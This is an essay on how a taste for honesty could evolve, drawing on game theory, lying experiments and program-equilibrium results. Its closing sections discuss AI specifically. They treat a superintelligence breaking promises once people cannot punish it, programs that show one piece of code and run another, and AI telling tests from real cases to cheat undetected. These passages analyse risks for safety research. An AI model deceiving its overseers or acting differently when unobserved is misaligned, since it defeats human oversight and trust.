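The economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who wants to release his victim but fears she will identify him to the police. She promises not to, but both know that once free she could break the promise without consequence. According to Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime of her own, so that each could expose the other. Few victims have such a crime to confess. But if the kidnapper could see that she was incapable of breaking her word, he could release her without a confession.

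The economist Robert Frank thought that emotions can make people easier to trust. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he pointed out that a blush may embarrass a liar by giving away the lie, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. He developed the idea in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988).

A simple game shows when this advantage is large enough. A truster decides whether to hand something over to a trustee, who has promised to share the proceeds:

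| What happens | Truster gets | Trustee gets |
|---|---|---|
| The truster keeps it | 1 | 1 |
| The truster hands it over and the trustee shares | 2 | 2 |
| The truster hands it over and the trustee keeps everything | 0 | 3 |

Suppose an honest trustee dislikes breaking a promise as much as losing 2. Keeping everything then feels like getting 1, so the trustee shares. A dishonest trustee has no such dislike and keeps everything. Selection depends only on the payoffs in the table, not on these feelings. In this method, which economists call the indirect evolutionary approach, agents choose according to their tastes, and tastes spread according to the payoffs they lead to. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered it in 1992, and Güth and Hartmut Kliemt used it to study when a conscience could survive.

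If trusters can tell whether a trustee is honest, they trust only the honest ones. Honest trustees then earn 2 while dishonest ones earn 1, so the taste for honesty spreads, even though it stops those who have it from earning 3 by betraying trust.

If trusters cannot tell honest trustees from dishonest ones, they trust everyone as long as more than half of trustees are honest. The dishonest then earn 3 and the honest 2, so the honest become rarer. Once the honest are a minority, trusters stop trusting anyone and all trustees earn 1, so a conscience that nobody can see never raises its owner's earnings.

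### How visible the taste has to be

Now suppose that trusters recognise a dishonest trustee with probability s, and trust everyone else. A dishonest trustee earns 1 if recognised and 3 otherwise, which averages 3 − 2s. An honest one earns 2. Honesty therefore wins if

3 − 2s < 2, or s > 1/2.

Trusters may also wrongly suspect an honest trustee. If they do so with probability f, the trustee earns 2 − f on average, and honesty earns more than dishonesty only if s > (1 + f)/2.

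Experiments suggest that people fall short of this standard when they judge strangers. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which about 24,000 people judged whether others were lying, and found that they were right 54% of the time. They recognised 47% of lies and mistook 39% of honest statements for lies. At these rates, a dishonest trustee in the trust game would earn 2.06 and an honest one 1.61. With 39% of honest trustees wrongly suspected, trusters would have to recognise about 70% of dishonest trustees for honest ones to earn more. And if four fifths of trustees were honest, a sensible truster would ignore such weak evidence, because 77% of the trustees who looked dishonest would be honest.

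Judging one statement by a stranger is harder than judging the character of someone familiar. In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993), participants talked for half an hour before playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Participants predicted their partners' choices better than chance. But familiarity may not help much. *Harnessing the Benefits of Honesty for Individuals, Relationships, and Society* (Le and Chopik) cites evidence that friends agree little about who is honest, and a study in which clinicians detected only 9% of their patients' lies.

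Trusters who also know what a trustee did in the past can recognise many more dishonest trustees. But in that case the taste for honesty survives because people have records of past behaviour, and it loses this protection wherever those records are missing.

Even if s is high enough, honesty may not spread while it is rare. If s is 0.6, a truster should trust a trustee it has not recognised as dishonest only if at least 29% of all trustees are honest. Below that, most unrecognised trustees are dishonest, so trusters refuse them all and the honest earn no more than anyone else. The calculation explains how honesty could persist once it is fairly common, but a single honest agent in a dishonest population gains nothing.

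Honesty may also never become universal, because looking closely takes effort. Suppose that a truster can learn a trustee's type for certain by looking, but that looking lowers the truster's payoff by 0.1. Looking is then worthwhile if more than 10% of trustees are dishonest. If fewer are, trusters stop looking, the dishonest earn 3 again, and their numbers recover. The population can settle with 10% of trustees dishonest and half of trusters looking, since the two kinds of trustee then earn the same. Frank's book also predicted that honest and dishonest people would coexist.

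### Mimics

A signal of honesty is valuable, so selection also favours dishonest agents that can imitate it. The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson objected in 2011 that "we cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible". Blushes and facial expressions evolved, and so did their links to feelings.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, showed that when players always see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable, which in a prisoner's dilemma means cooperation. If players never see each other's preferences and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone, selection leads them to behave as if they cared only about their own payoffs, so they defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

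Between these extremes, Dekel and colleagues found that a rare glimpse of an opponent's true preferences can be enough to unsettle an otherwise stable equilibrium. But Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that almost uninformative signals cannot unsettle a strict equilibrium (one in which any player who departs alone does worse), however often players receive them. Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so a population of defectors might give way if its members occasionally saw each other's preferences clearly, but not if they only ever had a faint impression of them. The 54% accuracy in lie-detection experiments is closer to the second case.

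In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. Each agent has some level of cleverness, and higher levels subtract more from its fitness. When a cleverer agent meets a less clever one, it has some chance of deceiving it. A successful deceiver sees the other agent's preferences and can make that agent believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If the deception fails, or the two are equally clever, each sees the other's preferences.

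In a prisoner's dilemma, they found, cooperation can be stable only if the gain from defecting on a cooperator is no greater than the "effective cost of deception". This is the cost of extra cleverness divided by the chance that it deceives the least clever agents, taken at whichever level makes the ratio smallest. Suppose that defecting gains 1 and that there is only one higher level, which costs 0.3:

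- If it deceives others 20% of the time, the effective cost is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. A clever defector gains 0.2 on average and pays 0.3, so cooperation survives.
- If it deceives others 50% of the time, the effective cost is 0.6. A clever defector gains 0.5 and pays 0.3, so defectors spread.

In the stable case, nobody is clever, because the ability to deceive gives no advantage when everyone cooperates. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that in the unstable case, populations may cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods in which clever and less clever agents coexist and play inefficiently.

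A further result weakens the commitment explanation. The condition above assumes that agents see each other's preferences perfectly when there is no deception. If they sometimes fail to, even slightly, cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma is no longer stable, however much agents lose by deceiving. Stability is a demanding test, and a taste that fails it might still be common for long periods, so Heller and Mohlin suggest using weaker tests or studying how populations change over time. But their result means the threshold of one half cannot be a complete explanation.

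The trust game has a similar weakness, because the calculation allowed only two kinds of trustee. Suppose a third kind openly breaks four promises in ten. A truster who knows this still expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from trusting it, which is more than the 1 it gets by not trusting. The trustee earns 2.4 on average, more than an honest one. Heller and Mohlin's stable populations avoid this because their members punish anyone who does not always cooperate.

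Trusters can also protect themselves by choosing among several trustees. An honest trustee is worth 2 to them and one who cheats occasionally is worth only 1.2, so the occasional cheat is matched only with trusters who cannot find anyone better. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect evolutionary approach is incomplete unless it accounts for how preferences determine who is matched with whom. Most models that use this approach, including Heller and Mohlin's, pair agents at random.

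### When like meets like

Honesty can also spread without being visible if honest agents tend to meet each other. Suppose everyone in the trust game trusts and takes each role half the time. Two honest agents average 2 each, and two dishonest ones average 1.5, because each gets 3 as a trustee and 0 as a truster. A dishonest agent paired with an honest one averages 2.5.

If dishonest agents are rare and pairs form at random, a dishonest agent nearly always meets an honest one, earns 2.5 and spreads. But if it meets another dishonest agent with probability σ, perhaps because both grew up in the same family or learned from the same people, it averages 2.5 − σ. Honesty then wins if σ is more than one half, even if agents can't recognise each other.

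Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, proved a much more general result of this kind. They considered a large population in which preferences are private and may take almost any form, and asked which would survive. The answer is a mixture of selfishness and morality. An agent with these preferences, choosing x against a partner who chooses y, acts as if to maximise

(1 − κ) × (its payoff from x against y) + κ × (its payoff if both chose x).

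The second part corresponds to asking "what if everyone did that?", a question Alger and Weibull trace to Immanuel Kant. They call κ the degree of morality and σ the index of assortativity, and show that selection favours a κ equal to σ. If σ is 0, selfishness prevails, as Dekel and colleagues had found.

In the trust game, an agent with these preferences values dishonesty at 2.5 − κ and honesty at 2, so it keeps its promises if κ is at least one half. Between siblings, σ is exactly one half. Most people are less likely than siblings to share a trait, but less morality is enough to resist a smaller temptation. If a dishonest trustee got 2.2 instead of 3, a κ of 0.1 would be enough. The model therefore predicts that agents will resist small temptations and give in to large ones, rather than never lie.

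Alger and Weibull's result concerns morality in general, not honesty in particular. An agent with the preferences they describe does not object to a lie if everyone would be better off telling such lies, so it would freely tell Pareto white lies, which benefit both the liar and the listener. Their model also excludes mimicry and partner choice. It shows that a concern for doing right can evolve even when others cannot observe it, but a distaste for lying itself needs an additional cause.

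### Mistakes about who is watching

Another explanation is that agents are often unsure whether a lie is safe. A scout, for example, may not know whether it will meet its partner again. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated agents that met some partners once and others repeatedly, with only an imperfect cue to tell them which was which. The agents evolved to cooperate even when they had good reason to think they would not meet the partner again.

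For example, when d is 0.8, the scout gains 4 by lying, while a future with the partner is worth 12. If the scout thinks there is a 40% chance of further meetings in which the partner would hold the lie against it, it loses 4.8 on average by lying, so it should be honest even though this meeting is probably the last. If d is 0.95, the future is worth 57, and a chance of just over 7% is enough.

A scout that works this out is still calculating, however. Uncertainty makes honesty the better choice more often than one might think, but a taste for honesty does better than calculation only if calculation has some drawback, such as mistakes. Suppose that 10% of meetings are safe for a liar and that the scout correctly identifies all of them. Lying in these gains it 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 per meeting, averaged over all meetings. In each of the other meetings, a lie gains 4 and loses 12, for a net loss of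 8. If the scout mistakes a fraction e of these for safe ones, it loses an average of 0.9 × 8 × e = 7.2e per meeting. It does worse than a scout that never lies if e is above 5.6%. If half of all meetings were safe, e would have to be above 50%. Mistakes therefore favour a taste for honesty mainly where safe lies are rare, as they may have been in small groups whose members met constantly.

A taste for honesty may also be easier to evolve. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the benefits of a good reputation lie far in the future, so genes that produce honesty only when reputation is at stake are hard to evolve. A general dislike of lying is simpler, because it doesn't require telling those situations apart from others. The book adds that this explains why people sometimes keep promises at a loss, and even choose death over dishonour, which doesn't help them reproduce.

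This argument faces several objections. An agent that knows how often it misjudges a situation can demand stronger evidence before it lies. It will then behave almost exactly like an honest agent, so selection will favour neither by much, apart from the effect of the effort that calculation takes. People can also plainly adjust their behaviour to whoever is present, so selection did produce some conditional rules. Zefferman (2014), in *Direct reciprocity under uncertainty does not explain one-shot cooperation*, objected that Delton and colleagues gave their agents too few strategies. The agents could either always defect, or cooperate first and then copy the partner, and the result no longer held when they had a wider choice.

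*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives a reason not to calculate that does not depend on the risk of mistakes. It analyses a game in which one player can check the size of a temptation before deciding whether to give in, and the other can see whether it checked. Suppose a lie usually gains the scout 4 but gains it 40 one time in ten, for an average of 7.6, while the partnership's future is worth 12. A scout that checks first will lie when it sees the 40, so the partner does well to leave any scout that checks. This gives the scout a reason not to check, because checking and then lying would gain it 7.6 on average but lose it 12.

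Someone who dislikes lying too much to consider what they would gain from it resembles a scout that does not check. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments in which people were less likely to check the cost of helping when others could see whether they checked, and observers placed more trust in those who helped without checking. But this explanation again requires visibility, since a partner who cannot see whether the scout checked has no reason to reward it for not checking.

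### What people do when a lie would pay

According to the theories, selection could have produced a taste for honesty but need not have. Experiments can test whether people have one. In *Deception*, Gneezy (2005) showed one participant, the sender, two ways of dividing money with another, the receiver. Only the sender knew the amounts. The sender gave the receiver a message saying which option would earn the receiver more, and the receiver then chose. Receivers never learned what the other option would have paid, so they could not find out whether the message was a lie. Most receivers followed the message, as most senders expected.

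To separate a dislike of lying from concern for the receiver, Gneezy had other participants choose directly between the same divisions, without sending any message:

| Gain to the sender | Loss to the receiver | Lied to get it | Took it when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

In each case, many people who would have taken the money were unwilling to lie for it. Senders also lied less when the receiver had more to lose, and Gneezy concluded that the dislike of lying depends on its consequences. Hurkens and Kartik (2009), in *Would I lie to you?*, showed that a simpler account fits the figures. The share who lied divided by the share who wanted the outcome is 55%, 40% and 58% in the three cases, and the differences may be due to chance. Perhaps about half of people will not lie in such a game, and the rest lie whenever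 they prefer the result. On that view, the receiver's loss affects whether people want the outcome but not how they feel about lying.

Even this experiment counts some deceivers as honest. Sutter (2009), in *Deception through telling the truth?!*, found that some senders told the truth because they expected the receiver not to believe it.

Gneezy's experimenters could also see who had lied. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013), in *Lies in Disguise*, prevented this by having participants roll a six-sided die in private and report the number. Participants received that number of Swiss francs, except that a six paid nothing. Nobody else could know whether a particular person had lied, but if everyone in a group was honest, each number should make up about 17% of the reports.

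In fact, 35% reported a five, 27% reported a four and only about 6% reported a six. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a six, so those who did were presumably honest. Honest people should roll every number equally often, so multiplying the share who reported a six (6.43% before rounding) by six gives an estimate that 39% of participants were completely honest. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that about 20% lied as much as they could. Others lied but did not claim the maximum, which is why more than a sixth of participants reported a four. Tripling the payments made little difference.

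*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. The average report was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is the average for an honest group and 1 is everyone claiming the maximum. People therefore gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's game, this would mean an average claim of about 3.1 francs, compared with 2.5 if everyone were honest and 5 if everyone claimed the maximum. Larger payments had little effect, although even the largest were only about $50.

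People may be even more honest outside the laboratory. Abeler, Becker and Falk (2014), in *Representative evidence on lying costs*, telephoned people at home in Germany and asked them to toss a coin and report the result. They received €15 if they reported tails and nothing otherwise. Only 44% reported tails, fewer than the 50% expected if everyone told the truth, so there was no sign of lying for gain.

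### Being honest and looking honest

These results do not yet show that people value honesty for itself. A participant who cares nothing for honesty may still want the experimenter to think well of her, and claiming a five looks more suspicious than claiming a four. If so, her apparent honesty comes from concern for her reputation, even though a good reputation can do her little good in this setting.

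Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond compared the predictions of many possible explanations and ran new experiments with more than 1,600 participants to choose between them. Participants lied much less when the experimenter could see the draw they were reporting, which should not have mattered if they only wanted to be honest. The results also don't fit a desire only to look honest, because participants who could not be caught should then have been willing to lie whenever a false report would not look suspicious. Abeler and colleagues concluded that most of the honesty they observed comes from a combination of wanting to be honest and wanting to be seen as honest.

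Other experiments make the desire to look honest easier to recognise:

- Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, found that more people told partial lies when the experimenter could not see the true number than when the experimenter could. Someone who knows that the experimenter will see through any lie gains nothing by choosing a modest one.
- Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, asked some participants to think of a number and then say whether it matched the roll of a die. Not even a hidden camera could expose a lie about what someone had been thinking. In this version people lied more, and larger payments led to more lying, which they did not do in the ordinary die-roll game.
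- Choshen-Hillel, Shaw and Caruso (2020), in *Lying to appear honest*, secretly arranged for some students to win every round of a private game of dice and coin tosses. About 24% of them reported fewer wins than they had, although this cost them money. Only 4% did so when the results were random.

The students in the last experiment lied even though it lost them money, because they cared more about looking honest than about being honest or getting the money. Listeners can encourage this kind of behaviour. Le and Chopik describe research in which people punished someone who admitted that lying is occasionally acceptable more harshly than someone who claimed that honesty is always the best policy but did not live up to it.

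Concern for appearances does not easily explain all the sixes reported in the die-roll game. A participant who rolled a six and cared only about money and reputation could have claimed two or three francs without arousing much suspicion. Some may have reported the six because it was the only number nobody would suspect, but it seems unlikely that all of them did. Participants may also have wanted to see themselves as honest. Le and Chopik report that people are most inclined to be honest when honesty supports a positive view of themselves. An agent with that motive will stay honest in private, unless it can deceive itself.

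The evidence suggests that many people have a real but limited preference for honesty itself, mixed with a desire for approval, and that perhaps a fifth have little or no such preference. Its strength also depends on how much a lie would gain, at least where exposure is impossible. The fourth premise set no limit on that gain, but for most people the preference seems to give way once the gain is large enough.

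### Lost wallets

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, tested the honesty of people who, unlike laboratory participants, did not know they were being studied. Research assistants took more than 17,000 wallets to banks, hotels, museums, post offices and other institutions in 355 cities in 40 countries. They told an employee they had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and left. Each transparent wallet held business cards with the supposed owner's name and email address, a shopping list and a key. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45 in local money.

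Employees contacted the owner about 40% of the time when there was no money and 51% of the time when there was. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15. In those countries, the rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Neither ordinary people nor professional economists had predicted this.

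People return wallets partly out of concern for the owner. When the researchers left out the key, which is valuable to the owner but useless to anyone else, the return rate fell by about 9 percentage points. But wallets with and without money both contained the key, so it cannot explain why money raised the rate. In a survey, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Cohn and colleagues concluded that people want to avoid seeing themselves as thieves. They found no sign that security cameras or witnesses accounted for the result.

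The study concerns honesty in the wider sense of not taking what belongs to others. An employee who keeps a wallet without saying anything has not lied, so the results do not show that people are less willing to lie when they would gain more. They do show that concern for being a decent person can grow along with the temptation, which would not happen in an agent that only weighed gains against risks.

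### Differences between societies

The share of employees who contacted the owner ranged from 14% in China to about 76% in Switzerland, counting wallets with and without money together. Some of this gap reflects the method. Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, repeated the study in ten Chinese cities and checked what happened to the wallets. About 27% of recipients sent an email, but about 78% of the wallets were still there for the owner to collect. Many employees had kept the wallet safe without sending an email, and the original measure would have counted them as dishonest.

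Die-roll experiments avoid this problem because everyone has to make a report. Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies*, ran one with 2,568 young people in 23 countries. Participants rolled twice and were supposed to report the first roll, with the same payments as in Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's game. Claims were higher in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. But the average claim did not come close to the maximum of 5 in any country. Many of the averages were nearer to 3.5, the average expected if people always reported the better of their two rolls. Participants seem to have misreported their rolls in a way they could excuse.

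These results suggest that people in every society tested have some reluctance to lie, but that its strength depends on where they grow up. Corruption may teach people to be dishonest, or dishonest people may produce corruption, and the comparison does not show which. Institutions can change within a few decades, much too fast for genes to keep up, so differences that go along with institutions probably come from learning. Cultures also differ in whom they expect people to be honest with. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that some do not expect their members to keep deals with strangers or foreigners.

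Selection can also act on learned values, because people may copy the values of those who do well. The models of Heller and Mohlin and of Alger and Weibull apply to copying as well as to inheritance. People would then learn to value honesty in societies where honest people prosper, but not where they are exploited. This is a weaker claim than saying that selection built a fixed taste for honesty into human nature.

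### What experiments cannot show about evolution

Experiments measure what people do now, not why they do it. An honest report in a private die-roll game could come from a preference for honesty that helped people's ancestors attract partners, a habit formed in daily life because most lies there are risky, a lesson from parents, or a sense that the experimenter might find out. All of these produce the same report, so more die-roll studies would not tell them apart.

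Evidence could favour one explanation over another. If the taste for honesty evolved as a commitment, honest people should be recognisable, but the evidence on lie detection counts against this. If it evolved because ancestors could not be sure that a lie was safe, honesty should fall when people are certain that nobody can catch them. Kajackaite and Gneezy's results fit this prediction, but a desire to look honest could also explain them. If it evolved because honest people tended to meet other honest people, people should be more honest in settings where their ancestors mostly dealt with relatives and neighbours, but this is difficult to test with strangers in a laboratory.

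Most of the participants in these studies also had little to gain from lying. Fifty dollars is small compared with a job, an election or an inheritance, and people who give up a few francs to stay honest may still lie when they could gain a thousand times more. No experiment has yet observed what happens to the preference for honesty without outside support, because participants who refuse to lie for an hour in a laboratory return to a world where honesty usually benefits them and other people praise it.

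## Whether honesty survives when minds can be read or trust is no longer needed

Reputation gives an agent no reason to be honest if others can read its mind, or if it is so powerful that it needs nobody's trust. When minds can be read, lies deceive nobody, so agents don't need to value honesty for its own sake. But valuing it that way may be the only thing that would keep a powerful agent honest.

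### Programs that read each other

Game theorists model readable minds as computer programs. Each player chooses a program to act on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before acting.

Suppose two scouts who will never meet again have searched different areas, and each gives the other one report. An honest report benefits the receiver by 3 but leaves the sender worse off by 1, because the sender gives up food it could have kept. A lie changes neither scout's payoff. Each scout therefore gets 2 if both are honest and 0 if both lie. If only one lies, the liar gets 3 and the honest scout gets −1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so scouts that cannot read each other's minds both lie.

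Now suppose each scout lets a program write its report. One possible program is honest if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise lies. A program can make this comparison without outside help because programmers can write code that reproduces its own text, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains. If both scouts use this program, each gets 2. A scout that switches to a different program receives a lie and gets 0 at best, so neither gains by switching.

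Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium in 2004. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), McAfee had described the same program in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and point out that two CliqueBots that differ in a single character lie to each other, even if they would otherwise behave identically. A program could instead run the other's code to see what it will do, but if both programs try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

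### How two FairBots come to trust each other

Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. For the scouts, cooperating means reporting honestly. FairBot searches for this proof in a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving statements of arithmetic. Logicians can translate statements about what a program will do into arithmetic, so the system can be used to prove statements about code. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot is never honest to a program that lies to it.

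When two FairBots meet, each needs a proof about the other before it will be honest, so one might expect both searches to fail. In fact both succeed, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. Let H be the sentence "both programs report honestly". Then:

1. Suppose that H has a proof.
2. Each program searches through all proofs, so each will find that the other is going to be honest.
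3. Each program's rule then makes it honest, so H is true.
4. This reasoning uses nothing but the programs' code, so the formal system can follow it too. The system can therefore prove "if H has a proof, then H is true".
5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that whenever a system can prove this about a sentence, it can also prove the sentence itself. So H has a proof.
6. Both programs find the proof, and both are honest.

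The theorem is surprising, because "if H has a proof, then H is true" sounds like something a system should be able to prove about any sentence. The usual argument for the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S has a proof, then H is true".

- Suppose that S has a proof. The system can check this proof, so it can prove both S and "S has a proof". Together they give it a proof of H.
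- If H has a proof, then H is true, by step 4. So if S has a proof, H is true.
- This is exactly what S states, so the system has now proved S.
- Since S has a proof, H follows, and the system has proved H as well.

Unlike CliqueBots, two FairBots are honest to each other even if their authors wrote them in different programming languages.

It matters that FairBot lies by default. Two programs that are honest by default, and lie only if they can prove that the other will lie to them, end up lying to each other, even though their rule sounds more trusting. The same reasoning now lets each prove that the other will lie.

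Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out what happens when such programs consider only proofs up to a certain length. If the limit is high enough, the program in each row gets these payoffs from the program in each column:

| | Always honest | Always lies | FairBot | Honest by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
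| Always lies | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Honest by default | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

No program gets more than 2 from FairBot, so a pair of FairBots is an equilibrium. A pair of programs that always lie is an equilibrium too, because neither scout can do better by switching alone. Readable code makes honesty possible in a single meeting but does not guarantee it.

### What readable code replaces

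FairBot has no reputation to protect, no future meetings to consider and no aversion to lying. It acts as an honest scout would because the other program's honesty depends on FairBot's own. But it also lies to an honest scout if it cannot prove that the scout is honest.

Reading another agent's beliefs solves a different problem from reading its decision procedure. If a partner can see what a scout believes, it doesn't need the scout's report. Seeing how the scout decides also lets the partner rely on the scout's promises, because it can work out what the scout will do when the time comes.

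Agents that value honesty for itself may even do badly among readable minds. Barasz and colleagues prefer a program called PrudentBot to FairBot. PrudentBot is honest only if it can prove that the other program will be honest to it and would lie to a program that always lies. It is therefore honest to FairBot and to other PrudentBots, but it lies to a program that is honest to everyone, gaining 3 while the other program gets −1. Barasz and colleagues defend lying to such a program on the grounds that many things in the world "cooperate" regardless of what anyone does. One of their examples is a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but doesn't, which nobody would repay by helping it spread.

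Whether selection would remove unconditional honesty depends on which programs are present. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which those with higher payoffs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, and in most of them programs that always cooperated survived alongside the FairBots. Unconditional cooperators and FairBots each earn 2 from both types, so selection favours neither. A few PrudentBots would change this, because they would earn 2 from FairBots and 3 from unconditional cooperators, and so would spread while the unconditional cooperators declined.

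A commenter on *Honorable AI* nevertheless expects honourable minds to be more common among creatures that evolved to read each other well, because they would reason more like these programs. FairBot's behaviour suggests that such creatures might be honourable only to those they can read.

### Proving which code is running

So far, each scout has run the code it showed. Suppose instead that one scout shows FairBot's code to the other but runs a program that always lies. The other scout's FairBot proves that the code it was shown will report honestly, so it reports honestly too and gets a lie in return.

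Duclaux and colleagues proved a general version of this. If each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees, then any equilibrium in which nobody randomises has the same outcome as one in the original game. So both scouts lie, however much harmless detail they can read about each other's code.

A proof about a piece of code cannot show that a machine is running it, because that is a fact about the physical world. An inspector could copy the machine's memory while it runs, or compare its logs with what the code should have done. This might show that the code ran, but not that nothing else ran beside it. If the inspector knew how much computing power the machine had, the inspector could make it use whatever the declared program did not need on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. This would leave no computing power for a secret program,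 unless the machine was faster than the inspector thought.

Testing a program's behavior has a similar weakness. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests deter cheating only if the program cannot distinguish them from real cases.

MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that two superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human, could keep an agreement without understanding each other's minds. They could jointly supervise the construction of a third, which would carry out the agreement, and transfer power to it in small steps. Each would need to understand only the machine they had built together.

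### The cost of proof

The original FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, which no real machine can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and speed. Two FairBots with limited searches are therefore still honest with each other if the limit is high enough. But Barasz and colleagues warn that even limited versions might need impractically long computations.

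Limited searches also create a new kind of failure. Suppose FairBot meets a program that lies to one particular opponent and is honest to everyone else. This program searches for a proof that it is facing that opponent, finds none, and is honest to FairBot. To be honest in return, FairBot has to prove that this search fails. Duclaux and colleagues showed that proving a search failed can take longer than the search itself. They found that FairBot's response depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, so FairBot may end up lying to a program that is honest to it.

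A program can simulate the other program instead of proving things about it, if it can keep the simulations from going on forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a FairBot that cooperates outright with a small probability. Otherwise it simulates the other program and cooperates if the simulated program does. If that probability is 5%, a chain of such programs simulating each other ends after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates by being honest, so the one simulating it is honest too, and so on back to the start. But the program is also honest to one liar in 20, which lowers its payoff by an average of 0.05 per liar.

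This does not extend easily to larger groups. If three such programs meet and each simulates the other two, every run starts 1.9 new runs on average, so the number of runs can grow without limit.

### Successors and self-modification

An agent that can rewrite itself may soon have different code, and even one that keeps its code can build a successor with different code. A proof about an agent's present code helps only if it also covers the agent's later versions and successors.

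If Anyone Builds It treats this as the main obstacle to a deal between people and an AI that may become a superintelligence. Establishing that the AI sincerely expects to keep its word would not be enough, because the AI could be wrong about how it will think later. People would have to work out how the later mind will decide. The MIRI staff compare the AI's position to that of an adult who made a promise at age four, though they warn against taking the comparison too far. They also know of no provable theorem that would guarantee good results for people from an AI acting in an unknown environment.

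Barasz and colleagues are equally cautious about their results. They call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code notably artificial, and think people's ability to read each other is only slightly comparable.

### An agent that needs nobody's trust

A superintelligence might not need to show its code to anyone. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence would not keep a promise to people, both because of its values and because of its incentives.

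The MIRI staff regard human honour as an evolved shortcut, and they doubt that AI training would find the same one. They compare honour to curiosity. A capable AI will investigate surprising things because this is useful, but it can do so without an emotion like human curiosity. It could likewise keep its word whenever this was useful without having a sense of honour. If it did come to care about promises, it would probably not care about them in quite the same way humans do.

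People could not punish a superintelligence for breaking its word, so it would lack that incentive to keep it. The MIRI staff find a precedent in the treaties that European powers made with Native Americans and broke once the tribes could no longer resist. The Europeans presumably had some sense of honour, so an evolved taste for honour does not always survive a large difference in power. But the MIRI staff also acknowledge that some Europeans mostly kept such agreements, and that many rulers generously rewarded foreigners who had supported them. The historical record therefore shows that honour towards the weak is unreliable but does not always disappear.

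The MIRI staff use an example about used cars to explain why an AI's honest record may not help. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman asks for $8,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart should buy only if the car has at least an 80% chance of working. Now suppose the salesman can tell which buyers are mechanics, and he sells working cars to them and broken ones to everyone else. His record with mechanics may be perfect, but an ordinary buyer who relies on it will lose $8,000.

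The MIRI staff think people dealing with an AI are in the position of the ordinary buyer, because they cannot tell how it will decide once it becomes a superintelligence. An AI that valued honesty just for its benefits would keep its word only to agents that could tell whether it would, much as FairBot does. The AI might offer tools for checking its honesty, but people could not be sure the tools worked. Even if some AIs really could bind themselves, people could not identify them, so the dishonest ones would ruin the chance of a deal for every AI.

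### The case for an honourable mind

The author of *Honorable AI*, who writes as Kaarel, proposes that people find a trustworthy AI of roughly human ability and let it gain power in exchange for a promise to protect them. Selfish AI systems would make the same promise, so the plan depends on choosing the right one. Kaarel thinks that two traits would make an AI suitable:

- It does not lie, and does not confuse itself so that it can say something false without technically lying.
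- It can commit itself, which means that it can turn itself into an agent that will do a certain thing, and can tell whether it has succeeded.

If such an agent prefers the deal to no deal, it wants to be able to say yes. It can say yes honestly only if it will keep the promise, so it commits itself, says yes and keeps its word. The incentive to keep the promise matters only when the agent makes the promise.

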